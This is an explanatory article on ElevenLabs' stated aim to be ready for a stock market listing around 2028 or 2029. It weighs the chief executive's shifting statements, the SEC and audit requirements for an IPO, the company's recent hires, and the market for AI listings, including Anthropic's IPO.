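# ElevenLabs' plan to be ready for a stock market listing by 2028 or 2029

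## What the chief executive said, and how the target has moved

ElevenLabs is an artificial intelligence company based in London that makes synthetic voices and sells software built on them. Two Polish entrepreneurs founded it in 2022, and it is still private. On 9 March 2026 its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, said that ElevenLabs plans to be ready in two to three years for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. He also said that it was considering a dual listing, in which its shares would trade on two exchanges, one of them in Warsaw.

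Staniszewski was speaking at the 26th Capital Market Conference of the Polish Chamber of Brokerage Houses, in Bukowina Tatrzańska, southern Poland. Brokers earn fees when companies list, and the Warsaw market was short of new listings. Jacek Jastrzębski, who chairs Poland's financial regulator, the KNF, told the same audience in his opening speech, *Let us use the opportunity of avoiding the errors of the past* (2026), that Warsaw's main share index had gained about 47% in 2025 but only a limited number of companies had gone public. He wanted more companies "from innovative sectors" to raise capital in Warsaw. He did not mention ElevenLabs, but a fast-growing AI company with Polish founders fits his description. Staniszewski therefore had good reason to speak warmly of Warsaw there, and the word "considering" did not commit him to anything.

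The date Staniszewski gave was for being ready to list. A company is IPO-ready when it has the accounts, internal controls, staff and governance it needs to list. It can then list within months, wait for a better market, or stay private for years. The Next Web (2026) kept to this wording in July, when it restated the March target as an aim "to be ready" within two to three years. Other outlets have reported similar remarks as a plan to list by a given year, which is a stronger claim than he made.

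### The company

Staniszewski founded ElevenLabs with Piotr Dabkowski, a friend from high school, according to *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors. He had previously worked with large companies and governments at the data analysis firm Palantir and helped launch a wealth management platform at the asset manager BlackRock, according to his speaker's profile in Deutsche Telekom's *Mati Staniszewski*. At a Warsaw event covered in XYZ's *ElevenLabs wants AI to sound human*, he said the company was founded on the idea that communication between people and machines would be the bottleneck, while most of the AI industry in 2022 was busy with "solving intelligence".

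ElevenLabs began with an AI text-to-speech model, which turns written text into spoken audio. It announced the first one, Eleven v1, in 2022 along with its first funding round, which valued the company at $9 million. The company cited that figure in a September 2026 post announcing a valuation of $22 billion (ElevenLabs, 2026). The post also introduced two newer text-to-speech models, Eleven v4 and a faster version, v4 Turbo.

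ElevenLabs has built two lines of products around these models. One is for creative work. It generates speech, music and sound effects, narrates books and articles, and copies particular voices. Tech.eu's *ElevenLabs raises $500M, says building towards IPO* reported that the company has struck deals with the actors Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey to use their voices. ElevenLabs also runs a marketplace where people can earn money from their voices. The other line, ElevenAgents, lets organisations set up voice agents, software that holds a spoken conversation and carries out tasks such as answering a customer's call or conducting a first job interview.

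ElevenLabs counts millions of developers, creators and businesses as users, but large organisations accounted for 55% of its revenue in September 2026, up from 40% a year earlier, according to the post in which ElevenLabs (2026) introduced its new finance chief. The post lists customers including Nvidia, Stripe, Klarna and Deutsche Telekom, along with governments "from Brazil to Ukraine".

Voice agents drive much of this shift. Dina (2026), in *‘Let our people share in some of the value’*, reported that ElevenAgents handles more than 15 million conversations a week, three times as many as in February. The company also says that users have launched 10 million agents on the platform, which works out to about one and a half conversations per agent per week. Many of those agents are probably trials or abandoned projects, and a much smaller number probably handle most of the conversations. The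 number of conversations is therefore a better measure of how much customers use the product than the number of agents.

The company employs more than 800 people. It has offices in London, New York, San Francisco, Warsaw and several other cities, and it opened one in Brussels in September 2026.

### Ways of selling shares, and ways of counting revenue

When investors buy shares in a private company, the price per share multiplied by the total number of shares gives its valuation. Two kinds of share sale have set ElevenLabs' valuation, and the money goes to different people in each.

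In a primary round, a company sells new shares and keeps the proceeds. Every earlier shareholder then owns a smaller fraction of the company, because there are more shares. In February 2026, ElevenLabs raised $500 million at a valuation of $11 billion in a primary round led by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital (Bloomberg, *AI Startup ElevenLabs More Than Triples Valuation to $11 Billion*, 2026).

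A tender offer is an organised sale of existing shares. The proceeds go to the sellers, usually employees, rather than to the company, and other shareholders' stakes don't shrink. In September 2025 ElevenLabs arranged a tender offer of $100 million at a valuation of $6.6 billion. Its *Announcing an Employee Tender Offer at $6.6B valuation* describes the offer as a chance for staff to gain "liquidity", that is, to turn shares into cash. A year later the company arranged another, for $300 million at a valuation of $22 billion. According to Dina, both employees and existing investors sold shares in that one.

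AI start-ups have taken to these sales because they compete hard for researchers and engineers, who have less reason to stay if they can't sell their shares, according to Reuters' *ElevenLabs explores employee stock sale at $22 billion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*. Employees at private companies have traditionally waited for the IPO to sell, so yearly tender offers remove some of the pressure to list.

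In an IPO, a company can issue new shares to raise money, and its existing owners can sell some of theirs. Unlike a private sale, an IPO is open to the general public, and afterwards anyone can trade the shares on an exchange. The law therefore requires the company to first publish a prospectus, which contains its audited accounts and describes the risks it faces. ElevenLabs has not published one.

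Until it does, outsiders have to judge its size mainly by annual recurring revenue (ARR). A company calculates ARR by scaling its current rate of subscription and contract income to a full year. If customers pay $50 million in the latest month under continuing contracts, the ARR is $600 million, even if the company earned far less over the previous twelve months. Companies define the measure for themselves, and auditors do not check it. A prospectus instead reports recognised revenue, which is the income the company earned in a past period under accounting rules.

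ARR and recognised revenue can differ widely when a company is growing quickly. ElevenLabs ended 2025 with an ARR of more than $330 million and had reached $700 million by November 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation*. Its recognised revenue for 2026 will presumably be well below $700 million, because it was earning at a lower rate for most of the year.

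### Five statements in sixteen months

Staniszewski has spoken publicly about an IPO at least five times since the summer of 2025, including when he gave the March target. The table shows the IPO timing each statement implies, counted from the day he made it.

| Date and occasion | What Staniszewski said | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2025, interview with CNBC | The company would like to be ready for an IPO within five years | Ready by July 2030 |
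| 4 February 2026, announcement of the $500 million round | The company is building "toward IPO and beyond" | No date |
| 9 March 2026, conference in Bukowina Tatrzańska | Ready in two to three years | Ready between March 2028 and March 2029 |
| 30 September 2026, report of his remarks to Sifted | Ready in two to two and a half years | Ready between September 2028 and March 2029 |
| 3 November 2026, Bloomberg Tech event in London | "A good goal" is to start IPO preparations in 2028 | Preparation starts between January and December 2028; no date for readiness |

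News reports turned the July 2025 statement about being ready to list into a goal of listing. Staniszewski told CNBC that the company would like to be ready within five years. Sifted's *ElevenLabs teases IPO timeline, pushes global expansion* (2025) presented this as a target for "a public float", and PYMNTS's *Voice AI Startup ElevenLabs Plans to Add Hubs Around the World* presented it as a plan to launch an IPO within that time, though it kept his condition, "if the market is right". He may have preferred to talk about readiness because a company can control whether its accounts are in order but can't control the market.

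Seven months later, the announcement of the $500 million round mentioned an IPO but gave no timetable. Tech.eu put the IPO in its headline, but the mention was the closing phrase of a long quotation about the company's progress. It adds little beyond confirming that ElevenLabs was still aiming for a listing.

The chief executive's March statement moved the latest date consistent with his words from July 2030 to March 2029, nearly sixteen months earlier. For the first time, there was also an earliest date.

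The timeline he gave Sifted in September falls within the March window. If he had repeated "two to three years", the window would have ended in September 2029. Instead, he cut the upper figure to two and a half years, which kept the end in March 2029, within about three weeks of where it had been. He seems to be counting down to a fixed date. The start of the window moved from March to September 2028, but this only rules out the earliest part of the range, which was half a year closer by then.

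The statements up to the end of September are consistent, and each one that included a date was at least as precise as the one before.

### The November statement

On 3 November, at the Bloomberg Tech event in London, Staniszewski said that ElevenLabs could start preparing for an IPO in 2028. Dina (2026) relayed the remark from a Bloomberg report by Yazhou Sun in *ElevenLabs IPO preparations could start in 2028, says its CEO*. The market research firm Sacra similarly reported that he called beginning preparations in 2028 "a good goal" but did not commit to a listing date.

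Taken literally, this means preparation would start in 2028, but five weeks earlier he had expected it to be nearly over that year. ElevenLabs would have fifteen months to be ready by the end of March 2029 if it started in January 2028, nine if it started in July, and four if it started in December. So the September and November statements can both be true only if ElevenLabs starts early in 2028 or does the work very fast.

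One explanation is loose wording. "IPO preparation" can mean the years of work that get a company ready to list, or only the last stage, in which the company hires banks, drafts the prospectus and presents itself to investors. If Staniszewski meant the last stage, there is no contradiction, because ElevenLabs would finish the earlier work in 2028 and start the formal process at about the same time.

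The company's actions support this. In September it hired a finance chief who had helped take the payments company Adyen public. The Information reported the appointment under the headline *ElevenLabs Hires CFO, Eyes 2028 IPO* and described ElevenLabs as one of several AI start-ups already "laying the groundwork" for a public offering. Preparation in the broad sense had clearly begun before November 2026. It would also have to begin before 2028, because a prospectus contains audited accounts for past years and a company that wanted to list in 2029 could not leave its 2027 bookkeeping until 2028.

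The way the remark was reported is a further reason for caution. The longest passage Dina quotes from Staniszewski on the subject gives no date. He said, "We’d love to IPO, build a public company," and went on to call an IPO a step in a longer journey. The year 2028 appears in Dina's paraphrase. A speaker asked about timing on stage may well name a year without thinking about which part of the process it refers to.

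The other explanation is that the plan has slipped. Nobody seems to have treated the remark as a mistake. More than three weeks later, Stasiuk (2026) wrote in *ElevenLabs celuje w wycenę 33 mld USD*, an article in the Polish business daily Puls Biznesu, that the company was considering starting its preparations in 2028, which matches the literal reading of the remark. The Information's headline makes the shift look even larger. In September the possible IPO was dated to 2028, but by November that was the year when work towards one might begin.

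ElevenLabs also had reasons to delay. Dina, following Bloomberg, noted that investors had begun to question the returns on AI spending and that their doubts had weighed on share prices. ElevenLabs had always made its listing depend on the state of the market, so it might reasonably have responded by giving itself more time. Stanciuc reported that by late November the company was also in early talks about a new funding round at a valuation of $33 billion, to start in early 2027. A company that can raise money privately on those terms does not need to hurry to list. These circumstances would help explain a change of mind by Staniszewski between September and November, but they don't show that he had one.

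One imprecise phrase in a stage interview seems a more likely explanation than a real delay. A delay would mean that Staniszewski abandoned a target he had kept steady from March to September, within weeks of hiring someone to meet it. A delay of some months is still possible, though, and a further statement from him could settle the question.

The two readings give dates less than two years apart. If the chief executive was speaking loosely, ElevenLabs should be ready between September 2028 and March 2029. If he meant exactly what the reports conveyed, and the work takes a year to eighteen months, the company would be ready between January 2029 and mid-2030. Even mid-2030 falls just within the five years he gave CNBC in July 2025.

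## The company's case: get ready first, then list

Staniszewski has been clearer about the order of events than about the date. In November he said that an IPO was "not an end in itself" but "a step in the journey", as Dina reported. On this view, ElevenLabs first builds a lasting business and gets its finances into the condition public investors expect, and only then chooses when to sell them shares. He has not argued the point at length in public, but his reasoning is easy to infer.

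### Why a company might wait

Listing too early is hard to reverse because buying out public shareholders is slow and expensive, but a company that is ready to list can put off its IPO for a year at modest cost.

Listed companies in the United States also report their results every three months, and the share price reacts to each report. Suppose ElevenLabs halved the price of its text-to-speech models to win more customers for its voice agents, and revenue dipped for two quarters before recovering. While private, it could explain the decision to a small group of investors, but if it were listed, its shares might fall on the day it reported the figures, and staff who own shares would lose money on paper. Managers who expect this may avoid a price cut even when it is the right decision. The risk is greater for a company that is still changing what it sells and to whom, and ElevenLabs has moved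 quickly from individual users towards large organisations.

ElevenLabs' new finance chief, Ethan Tandowsky, became chief financial officer of Adyen in 2023. In August of that year, Adyen's shares lost more than a third of their value in one day after half-year results showed slower growth and heavy spending on new staff. Adyen published full results only twice a year at the time, which did not protect it from the fall and may have made the surprise worse. It began adding quarterly updates that autumn.

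Adyen's experience is relevant to the American rule on quarterly reporting, which may soon change. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, proposed letting companies report twice a year instead (SEC (2026) sets out the new form they would use). If the SEC adopts the change during 2026, companies whose financial year ends in December could first choose it in early 2027, according to Debevoise's *Breaking the Quarterly Cycle* (2026). ElevenLabs would then have the option from its first day as a listed company, so quarterly reporting would be a weaker reason to wait.

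It would probably be only a little weaker. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce noted that companies may keep reporting quarterly because their investors demand it or their peers do it, according to Governance Intelligence's *Disclosure shake SEC proposes six monthly reporting regime*. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), four academics argued that the SEC had overstated the benefits of the change and understated its harms. A young AI company with a high valuation would find it hard to persuade investors to accept less information than its rivals provide.

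A weakness of the argument for waiting is that it could justify delaying a listing indefinitely. A company growing as fast as ElevenLabs will always be in the middle of some change it would rather finish in private. Readiness is a more useful test than maturity because it consists of particular tasks, most of which take a fairly predictable time.

### What has to be in place before a filing

ElevenLabs has not decided where it would list. American requirements are among the most demanding, so a company that met them would probably have done much of the work for a listing elsewhere. The SEC has separate rules for "foreign private issuers", broadly companies incorporated abroad that are not mostly owned or run by Americans. ElevenLabs has American venture capital firms among its main investors, so it is safer to assume the ordinary domestic rules would apply.

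The longest task is producing audited accounts. A company with yearly revenue below $1.235 billion generally counts as an "emerging growth company" and needs two years of audited accounts for an IPO, according to Deloitte's *Emerging Growth Companies*. Larger companies need three. The auditor must be registered with the American body that oversees audits of listed companies and meet the SEC's independence rules. An audit that satisfied private investors may not meet those standards, in which case the earlier years must be audited again.

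Before anyone can audit its revenue, ElevenLabs has to decide when to count it and how much to count. If a customer pays $1.2 million in advance for a year of service, the company recognises $100,000 a month. The amount is harder to decide for sales in its voice marketplace. If a user pays $100 for work in an actor's voice and ElevenLabs passes $60 to the actor, its revenue could be $100 or $40, depending broadly on whether ElevenLabs or the actor is supplying the service. The company keeps the same amount of money either way, but its reported revenue and profit margin would be very different. Settling these policies early is best because a later correction could mean restating past years.

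Internal financial controls are the checks that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. One common control bars the employee who approves a contract from also recording its revenue. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) of the act requires management to assess these controls and report on them each year, and Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to test them and report its own opinion, a step called attestation.

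A newly listed company can leave both reports out of its first annual report. Deloitte's *Key Benefits Available to EGCs and Non-EGCs* lists omitting management's assessment as one of the available reliefs. A company can also list with a "material weakness", a flaw that could let a significant error through, as long as it discloses the problem, and many fast-growing companies have done so. But the chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the accounts from the first regular report onwards, so they have good reason not to rely on the grace period.

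Companies are not required to publish forecasts, but investors expect some guidance, and missing it in the first few quarters after listing does lasting damage to management's credibility. Finance departments therefore practise by closing the books each quarter as if the company were already listed and comparing the results with their forecasts.

ElevenLabs would have found it difficult to forecast its revenue in 2026. Sacra's *ElevenLabs* estimates that the company's annualised revenue passed $500 million in April, reached $600 million in June and reached $700 million in November. A forecaster who extended the pace of April to June would have expected about $850 million by November, which is $150 million too high. The estimates are rough, and the company's staff can see what outsiders can't, such as contracts that are about to start or end. Still, an error of that size in a listed company's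 guidance would be serious.

The board has to change too. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq generally require a company to have, within a year of listing, a majority of independent directors and an audit committee of at least three members, all independent. This committee chooses the auditor and oversees the accounts. Companies usually want its chair in place well before they file, because a director who joins in the last month has little time to check two years of figures.

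### How long the lighter rules would last

A company can keep emerging growth status for up to five financial years after its IPO. These companies need fewer years of accounts and disclose less about executive pay. They lose the status early if yearly revenue reaches $1.235 billion, if they issue more than $1 billion of non-convertible debt in three years, or if they become what the SEC's *Emerging Growth Companies* calls a "large accelerated filer". According to Gibson Dunn (2024), a company that loses the status has to provide three years of audited accounts and an auditor's attestation of its controls.

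For an IPO in late 2028, the SEC would look at revenue for 2027. ElevenLabs would probably stay under the $1.235 billion limit, though perhaps narrowly. If ARR rises steadily through 2027 and is a fair guide to what the company earns, recognised revenue for the year would be roughly halfway between the opening and closing ARR. Assuming ARR is about $720 million at the end of 2026, it would have to grow 2.4-fold in 2027, to about $1.75 billion, for revenue to reach the limit. ARR grew nearly 2.2-fold in 2026, and the same growth in 2027 would produce revenue of about $1.15 billion.

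ElevenLabs' size would end the lighter treatment soon after the IPO in any case. Under the current rules, a company broadly becomes a large accelerated filer once outside investors hold at least $700 million of its shares and it has reported publicly for a year. If ElevenLabs were valued at $22 billion, it would meet the $700 million threshold with a little over 3% of the company in outside hands. If it listed in October 2028, its auditor would have to attest to its controls in the annual report for 2029. The controls would need to work throughout that year, so the company would have to design and test most of them before listing.

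The SEC has proposed changing this as well. Its plan, published on 19 May 2026, would reduce five overlapping categories of company to two and raise the $700 million threshold to $2 billion, according to Cleary. More important for ElevenLabs, no company of any size could become a large accelerated filer until it had reported publicly for 60 months in a row. A&O Shearman points out in *SEC proposes sweeping reforms to public company filer status framework* that this five-year period would cover every newly public company, including those with too much revenue to qualify as emerging growth companies today. If ElevenLabs listed in October 2028, it could go without attestation until its annual report for 2033, four years longer than under the current rules. The $1.235 billion limit would also matter much less.

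SEC chair Paul Atkins defended the plan as a balance between raising capital and protecting investors. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposals to Expand Emerging Growth Company Accommodations*, Atkins (2026) said that about 81% of companies would get the lighter treatment, up from the 52% that now get at least some of it, but that the rest account for about 93.5% of the market value held by outside investors. The law professor George Georgiev (2026) objected that Congress had designed lighter rules as a temporary stage, and that the plan would make them the normal condition for most companies. ElevenLabs would be far larger than the companies that Atkins's percentages suggest the plan is meant to help, but its relief would be temporary, as Georgiev says Congress intended.

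By 1 September the SEC had stopped taking comments on its proposed rules but had not issued final ones. Cahill, in *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026), expected it to finalise them promptly. Maynard Nexsen wrote in *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting* (2026) that the changes could take effect as early as 2027 if the SEC adopted them before the end of 2026. In November the SEC also proposed cutting what companies disclose about executive pay, according to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*.

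A company planning to list in late 2028 would be wise to prepare for the stricter rules anyway. The United States elects a president in November 2028, and a new administration could appoint an SEC chair who wants to restore those rules. Designing controls that an auditor can test is also much easier at 800 employees than at several thousand.

### From the confidential draft to the first trade

The formal process starts when a company sends the SEC a draft registration statement, which contains the prospectus. It can do this confidentially. The SEC allowed confidential submission for emerging growth companies in 2012, for all companies planning an IPO in 2017, and for a wider set of offerings in 2025 (Fried Frank (2025)). ElevenLabs could therefore submit confidentially even if its revenue passed the limit for emerging growth companies. Confidentiality helps a company with strong competitors,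 because if it withdraws before filing publicly, its rivals never see its profit margins.

SEC staff expect the draft to be "substantially complete" when the company first submits it, with a signed audit report for the years it covers, according to guidance in the SEC's *Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act*. They usually reply with written comments in about four weeks. They might well ask ElevenLabs how it calculates ARR and how it treats payments to the owners of voices. The company then answers and revises the draft, often several times.

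It must then file publicly at least 15 days before it starts its roadshow, the meetings in which executives present the company to large investors. During the roadshow, which typically lasts a week or two, the banks running the IPO collect orders to see how many shares investors would buy at each price. The company and its banks agree on the final price, usually the evening before trading begins.

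### Counting back from October 2028

The table works backwards from an IPO in the last week of October 2028, near the start of the window that Staniszewski's September remarks imply. It uses current rules and assumes ElevenLabs qualifies as an emerging growth company.

| When | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Late October 2028 | The company and its banks set the price, and trading begins |
| Mid-October 2028 | The roadshow starts |
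| Late September 2028 | The company files publicly, with accounts to the end of June |
| June to September 2028 | SEC staff send comments, and the company revises the draft |
| Late May 2028 | The company submits a confidential draft with audited accounts for 2026 and 2027 |
| January to April 2028 | The company hires banks and lawyers, and the auditor finishes the 2027 accounts |
| 2027 | The auditor finishes the 2026 accounts; the company practises quarterly closes and forecasts, documents its controls, and recruits independent directors |
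| Rest of 2026 | The company has a finance chief and a qualified auditor, fixes its revenue policies, and makes sure its records for the whole year can survive an audit |

A three-week delay in the summer could easily push the IPO into 2029. The presidential election falls on 7 November, and companies tend to avoid pricing an IPO in a week when markets may swing. By about the middle of that month, the June accounts would be too old under the current rules, so the company would need figures to the end of September and more work from its auditor.

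The work for 2026 is the hardest to postpone, because that year would be the first in the prospectus and it is almost over. A company can hire directors late or draft a prospectus quickly, but it can't go back and keep better records. If ElevenLabs grew so fast in 2027 that it lost emerging growth status, it would also need audited accounts for 2025, when it was much smaller and Tandowsky had not yet arrived. Delaying the listing until the spring of 2029 would be less awkward, because even if the company then needed three years of accounts, they would cover 2026 to 2028.

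Under this calendar, the company would also hire banks in early 2028, which fits the looser reading of Staniszewski's November comment about starting preparations that year.

But the rules alone do not explain why ElevenLabs needs until late 2028. If it already has suitable audited accounts for 2025 and can complete those for 2026 by the spring of 2027, it could submit a draft soon afterwards and list that autumn. It would have less practice at forecasting and a newer board, and it might have to disclose a material weakness, but other companies have listed in that state. ElevenLabs therefore seems either to be choosing to wait about a year longer than it must, or to lack usable accounts for 2025. It has to justify the extra year on business grounds.

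### What ElevenLabs has done so far

The clearest step is Tandowsky's appointment, which the company announced on 8 September 2026. He joined Adyen's finance team in 2016 and worked on its 2018 IPO, and Adyen's revenue grew twentyfold during his time there, according to ElevenLabs. He had about two years at Adyen before it listed and would have about two at ElevenLabs before October 2028, which may point to a similar timetable. Adyen had disclosed by 1 July that he would leave at the end of August (Pizzolato, 2026, *Adyen appoints interim CFO, chief product officer*). If he was leaving for ElevenLabs, the recruitment probably began in the spring or early summer, not long after Staniszewski gave his March target.

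Adyen listed in Amsterdam, outside the Sarbanes-Oxley rules, and Tandowsky was on its finance team at the time but did not yet lead it. So for a New York listing he would need colleagues who know SEC reporting well, and a chief accounting officer with that background would be a natural next hire.

Six days before announcing his appointment, ElevenLabs hired Ashley Kramer from OpenAI, where she led sales to businesses. She is its first chief revenue officer (Dina, 2026, *ElevenLabs hires OpenAI's Ashley Kramer as its first chief revenue officer*) and is responsible for worldwide sales and relationships with partner companies. She previously held senior posts at the software companies GitLab, Alteryx and Tableau (ElevenLabs), all of which have been listed in New York.

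Kramer's appointment is mainly about growth, but it also matters for readiness because a finance chief's forecast depends on what the sales team expects to sell. Revenue from large customers on yearly contracts is easier to predict than revenue from individuals who can cancel monthly. Voice agent revenue is harder to predict where customers pay by use, because it rises and falls with the number of calls.

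She also takes over a demanding sales culture. In April Carles Reina, head of go-to-market, said salespeople had to bring in 20 times their base salary each year or lose their jobs, according to The Next Web's *ElevenLabs VP warns sales candidates* (2026). Such targets can produce fast growth, but they can also tempt staff to rush deals through before a deadline or promise customers easy exits, which makes later quarters harder to forecast and gives an auditor more contracts to examine closely.

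Andrew Reed, a partner at Sequoia Capital, joined the board when his firm led the February funding round. Stock exchanges often accept a director from an investment firm as independent of management. But audit committee members face a stricter test, which can exclude people tied to a very large shareholder, so Reed may not qualify for that committee.

Growth in staff makes preparing for a listing both easier and harder. ElevenLabs had about 350 employees when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published *Where you build is who you are*, and it now has more than 800. With more people, the company can separate duties that one person used to combine. But more people can also sign contracts or approve spending, and they are spread across offices in several countries with different tax and employment laws.

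The choice of new shareholders also suggests that ElevenLabs is preparing for a listing. Wellington and T. Rowe Price, which led the September tender offer, are large fund managers that mostly buy listed shares. ElevenLabs said they have "the experience our next stage of growth requires". Such firms are among the main buyers in most large IPOs, and these two will already know the company when it presents itself to IPO investors.

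### Does hiring a finance chief say anything about timing?

A sceptic would answer that the appointment is weak evidence of a plan to list, because a business with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue needs a senior finance executive either way. The payments company Stripe hired General Motors' finance chief in 2020 and was still private five years later. The Information linked the appointment to 2028, but ElevenLabs did not mention plans for an IPO in its own announcement. It said it made the appointment because the business is becoming more complex.

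Tandowsky's appointment as finance chief doesn't indicate whether ElevenLabs will list in 2028 or 2030, because the company would want the same person for either date. It is some evidence that the company expects to list, since Staniszewski singled out Tandowsky's "valuable experience as CFO of a public company". Without an experienced finance chief by the end of 2026, ElevenLabs would have struggled to prepare that year's accounts for a prospectus, and a listing in late 2028 would have looked doubtful. The appointment keeps that date possible but doesn't make it much more likely that the company will list then.

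There is no public evidence that ElevenLabs has met several other requirements. It has not published group accounts audited to American standards, explained how it recognises revenue from voice agents or its marketplace, or reported on its financial controls. It has issued no forecasts that outsiders could check against results, and it does not appear to have announced an audit committee or an independent director with an accounting background.

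Most of these gaps are weak evidence that ElevenLabs is unprepared, because private companies seldom publish such things and much of the work may be under way. The gap on the board is more informative because companies usually announce new directors. On the calendar above, ElevenLabs would want to appoint its audit committee chair during 2027. If it hasn't done so by the end of that year, an IPO in October 2028 would look unlikely.

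## The cases for listing sooner and for staying private

If its accounts for 2025 are usable, ElevenLabs could list in the autumn of 2027, about a year earlier than its plan suggests. It could also put off an IPO indefinitely and keep selling shares privately. No investor or analyst appears to have argued in public for an earlier IPO, although some investors are keen to join the company's next private round. Nobody prominent seems to be urging ElevenLabs never to list, either, but Staniszewski has explained why he favours regular tender offers. The arguments for both options therefore rest mostly on the experience of comparable companies.

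### Selling while investors are keen to buy

The argument for listing sooner is that investors may be much less willing to buy AI shares in late 2028 than they are now. A company that misses a strong market can wait years for another. Klarna, a Swedish payments company and ElevenLabs customer, raised private money at a valuation of $45.6 billion in June 2021. Technology shares then slumped, and about a year later Klarna had to accept a valuation of $6.7 billion. It listed in September 2025 at about $15 billion. With an IPO in 2021, Klarna could have sold far more shares near the top of the market.

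ElevenLabs would also face more competition for investors' money if it waited. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. Fund managers usually limit how much they hold in one industry, so a very large OpenAI offering could leave them with less room for a smaller AI company a year later. If OpenAI's offering went badly, they might not want to invest in a smaller AI company at all.

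Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 is the best evidence that demand is strong today. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold its shares at $83 each, above its earlier target of $70 to $78, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The IPO broke the $75 billion record set by the rocket company SpaceX.

Reports of how much Anthropic raised differ because they count different sales. The base offering brought in $81.3 billion. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately, at the same price, to seven companies that make chips or sell computing power, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts both. A day after trading began, Anthropic (2026) announced a higher total because the banks running the IPO had used their option to buy 15% more shares at the offer price.

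| Sales counted | Shares | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| Base offering | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Base offering and private placement | 1,293 million | $107.3 billion |
| Base offering and the banks' option | 1,127 million | $93.5 billion |
| All three | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

The figures without the private placement are the better guide to public demand, because companies that supply Anthropic, or hope to, have reasons to buy its shares that ordinary fund managers don't have.

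Trading since then has been erratic. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By Thanksgiving, a week later, they had fallen below $83. They then climbed to a new high of $123.20 (Terrats, 2026, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*), and on 4 December they stood 45% above the offer price.

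Terrats, whose company builds products on Claude, rightly argues that two weeks is too short to judge Anthropic's IPO. He also notes that 11 of the 15 largest American IPOs since 2006 were trading below their offer price after a year. Anthropic will reach the one-year mark in November 2027, about when ElevenLabs would list if it went early.

### A harder autumn for smaller companies

Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion when it listed, over fifty times ElevenLabs' latest valuation. Investors who want to own the leading AI company may not want a company that specializes in voices. In *Anthropic is now AI's bellwether* (Garfinkle, 2026), Woodson Martin, who runs the software company OutSystems, predicts that once investors can study the finances of a leading AI developer, they will ask smaller companies to prove that rivals can't easily copy them.

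Other listings in 2026 support this caution. By 16 November, the year's ten largest Wall Street IPOs were trading 20.5% below their offer prices on average, according to Stenlund's *Börsnoteringarna har slutat i fiasko* (2026). A company keeps the money it raised if its shares fall after an IPO, but the fall hurts employees, who often have to wait about six months before they can sell most of their shares. Buyers who have just lost money also tend to offer less for the next new listing.

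AI companies were affected too. In September, *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious* (Goswami, 2026) found that the main AI investments were holding up while smaller deals had become fragile. A month later, a South Korean AI infrastructure company's shares fell 32% on their first day of trading, even though small investors had ordered 400 times the shares available to them, according to *Retail Investors Oversubscribed This AI IPO 400 Times. It Fell 32% Anyway* (Ehsan, 2026). Investors often order far more shares than they want when they expect to receive only a small fraction of their order, so a large order book can lead a company to overestimate demand.

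The most prominent postponement was by Oura, a Finnish-founded maker of health-tracking rings. On 29 September it put off an IPO that would have raised up to $2.2 billion, a week after launching it. Oura said it was profitable, expected revenue to grow by 90% in its financial year and had seen strong demand for the shares. Its chief executive, Tom Hale, said "we have the luxury of choosing our moment". But the shares had looked likely to sell at the bottom of the $40 to $44 range, according to an unnamed source cited in *‘We have the luxury of choosing our moment’* (Dina, 2026).

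Some of Oura's difficulties were its own and don't apply to a company that sells software to large businesses. Existing shareholders were selling 36.5 million of the 50 million shares on offer, so most of the proceeds would have gone to them rather than to Oura. *Why Oura really pulled its IPO* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Wall Street experts also suspected that the valuation was too high and that investors feared competition from Apple. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, pointed to the money investors had lost on earlier makers of a single type of gadget, such as GoPro and Fitbit.

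The wider pattern is more relevant to ElevenLabs. Seven companies postponed or withdrew American IPOs of at least $50 million in the third quarter, up from four in the second, according to figures Dina cited from the research firm Renaissance Capital. Renaissance blamed rising interest rates, a surge in bond yields and fears of a slowdown in AI spending, as Associated Press' *Smart ring maker Oura puts off initial public offering* (2026) also reported. Higher bond yields are particularly bad for fast-growing companies because most of their expected profits lie years ahead, and investors pay less for distant profits when safe bonds offer a better return.

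Doubts about AI spending come from the gap between what technology companies spend on data centres and what customers pay them for AI. On 4 December AI-related shares fell after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at roughly $50 billion for two months, about 20% below its internal expectations. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12% that day. A glut of computing power might help ElevenLabs, which pays for the computing its models use. But investors who lose confidence in AI often sell shares in strong and weak companies alike, and an IPO that week would have been hard to price.

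### An earlier listing is a narrow bet

ElevenLabs cannot sell shares into the market of November 2026 because it has no prospectus. Listing early would help only if demand for shares lasts until the autumn of 2027 and then fades before the autumn of 2028. If demand fades sooner, the company will have rushed its preparations for nothing. If it lasts longer, ElevenLabs could have listed a year later with a more experienced board and better forecasts.

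ElevenLabs could also protect itself more simply by raising money privately while valuations are high. The round under discussion at a $33 billion valuation would do this if the talks succeed. A large cash balance would let the company wait out a bad market for years, although it would not protect the value of employees' shares.

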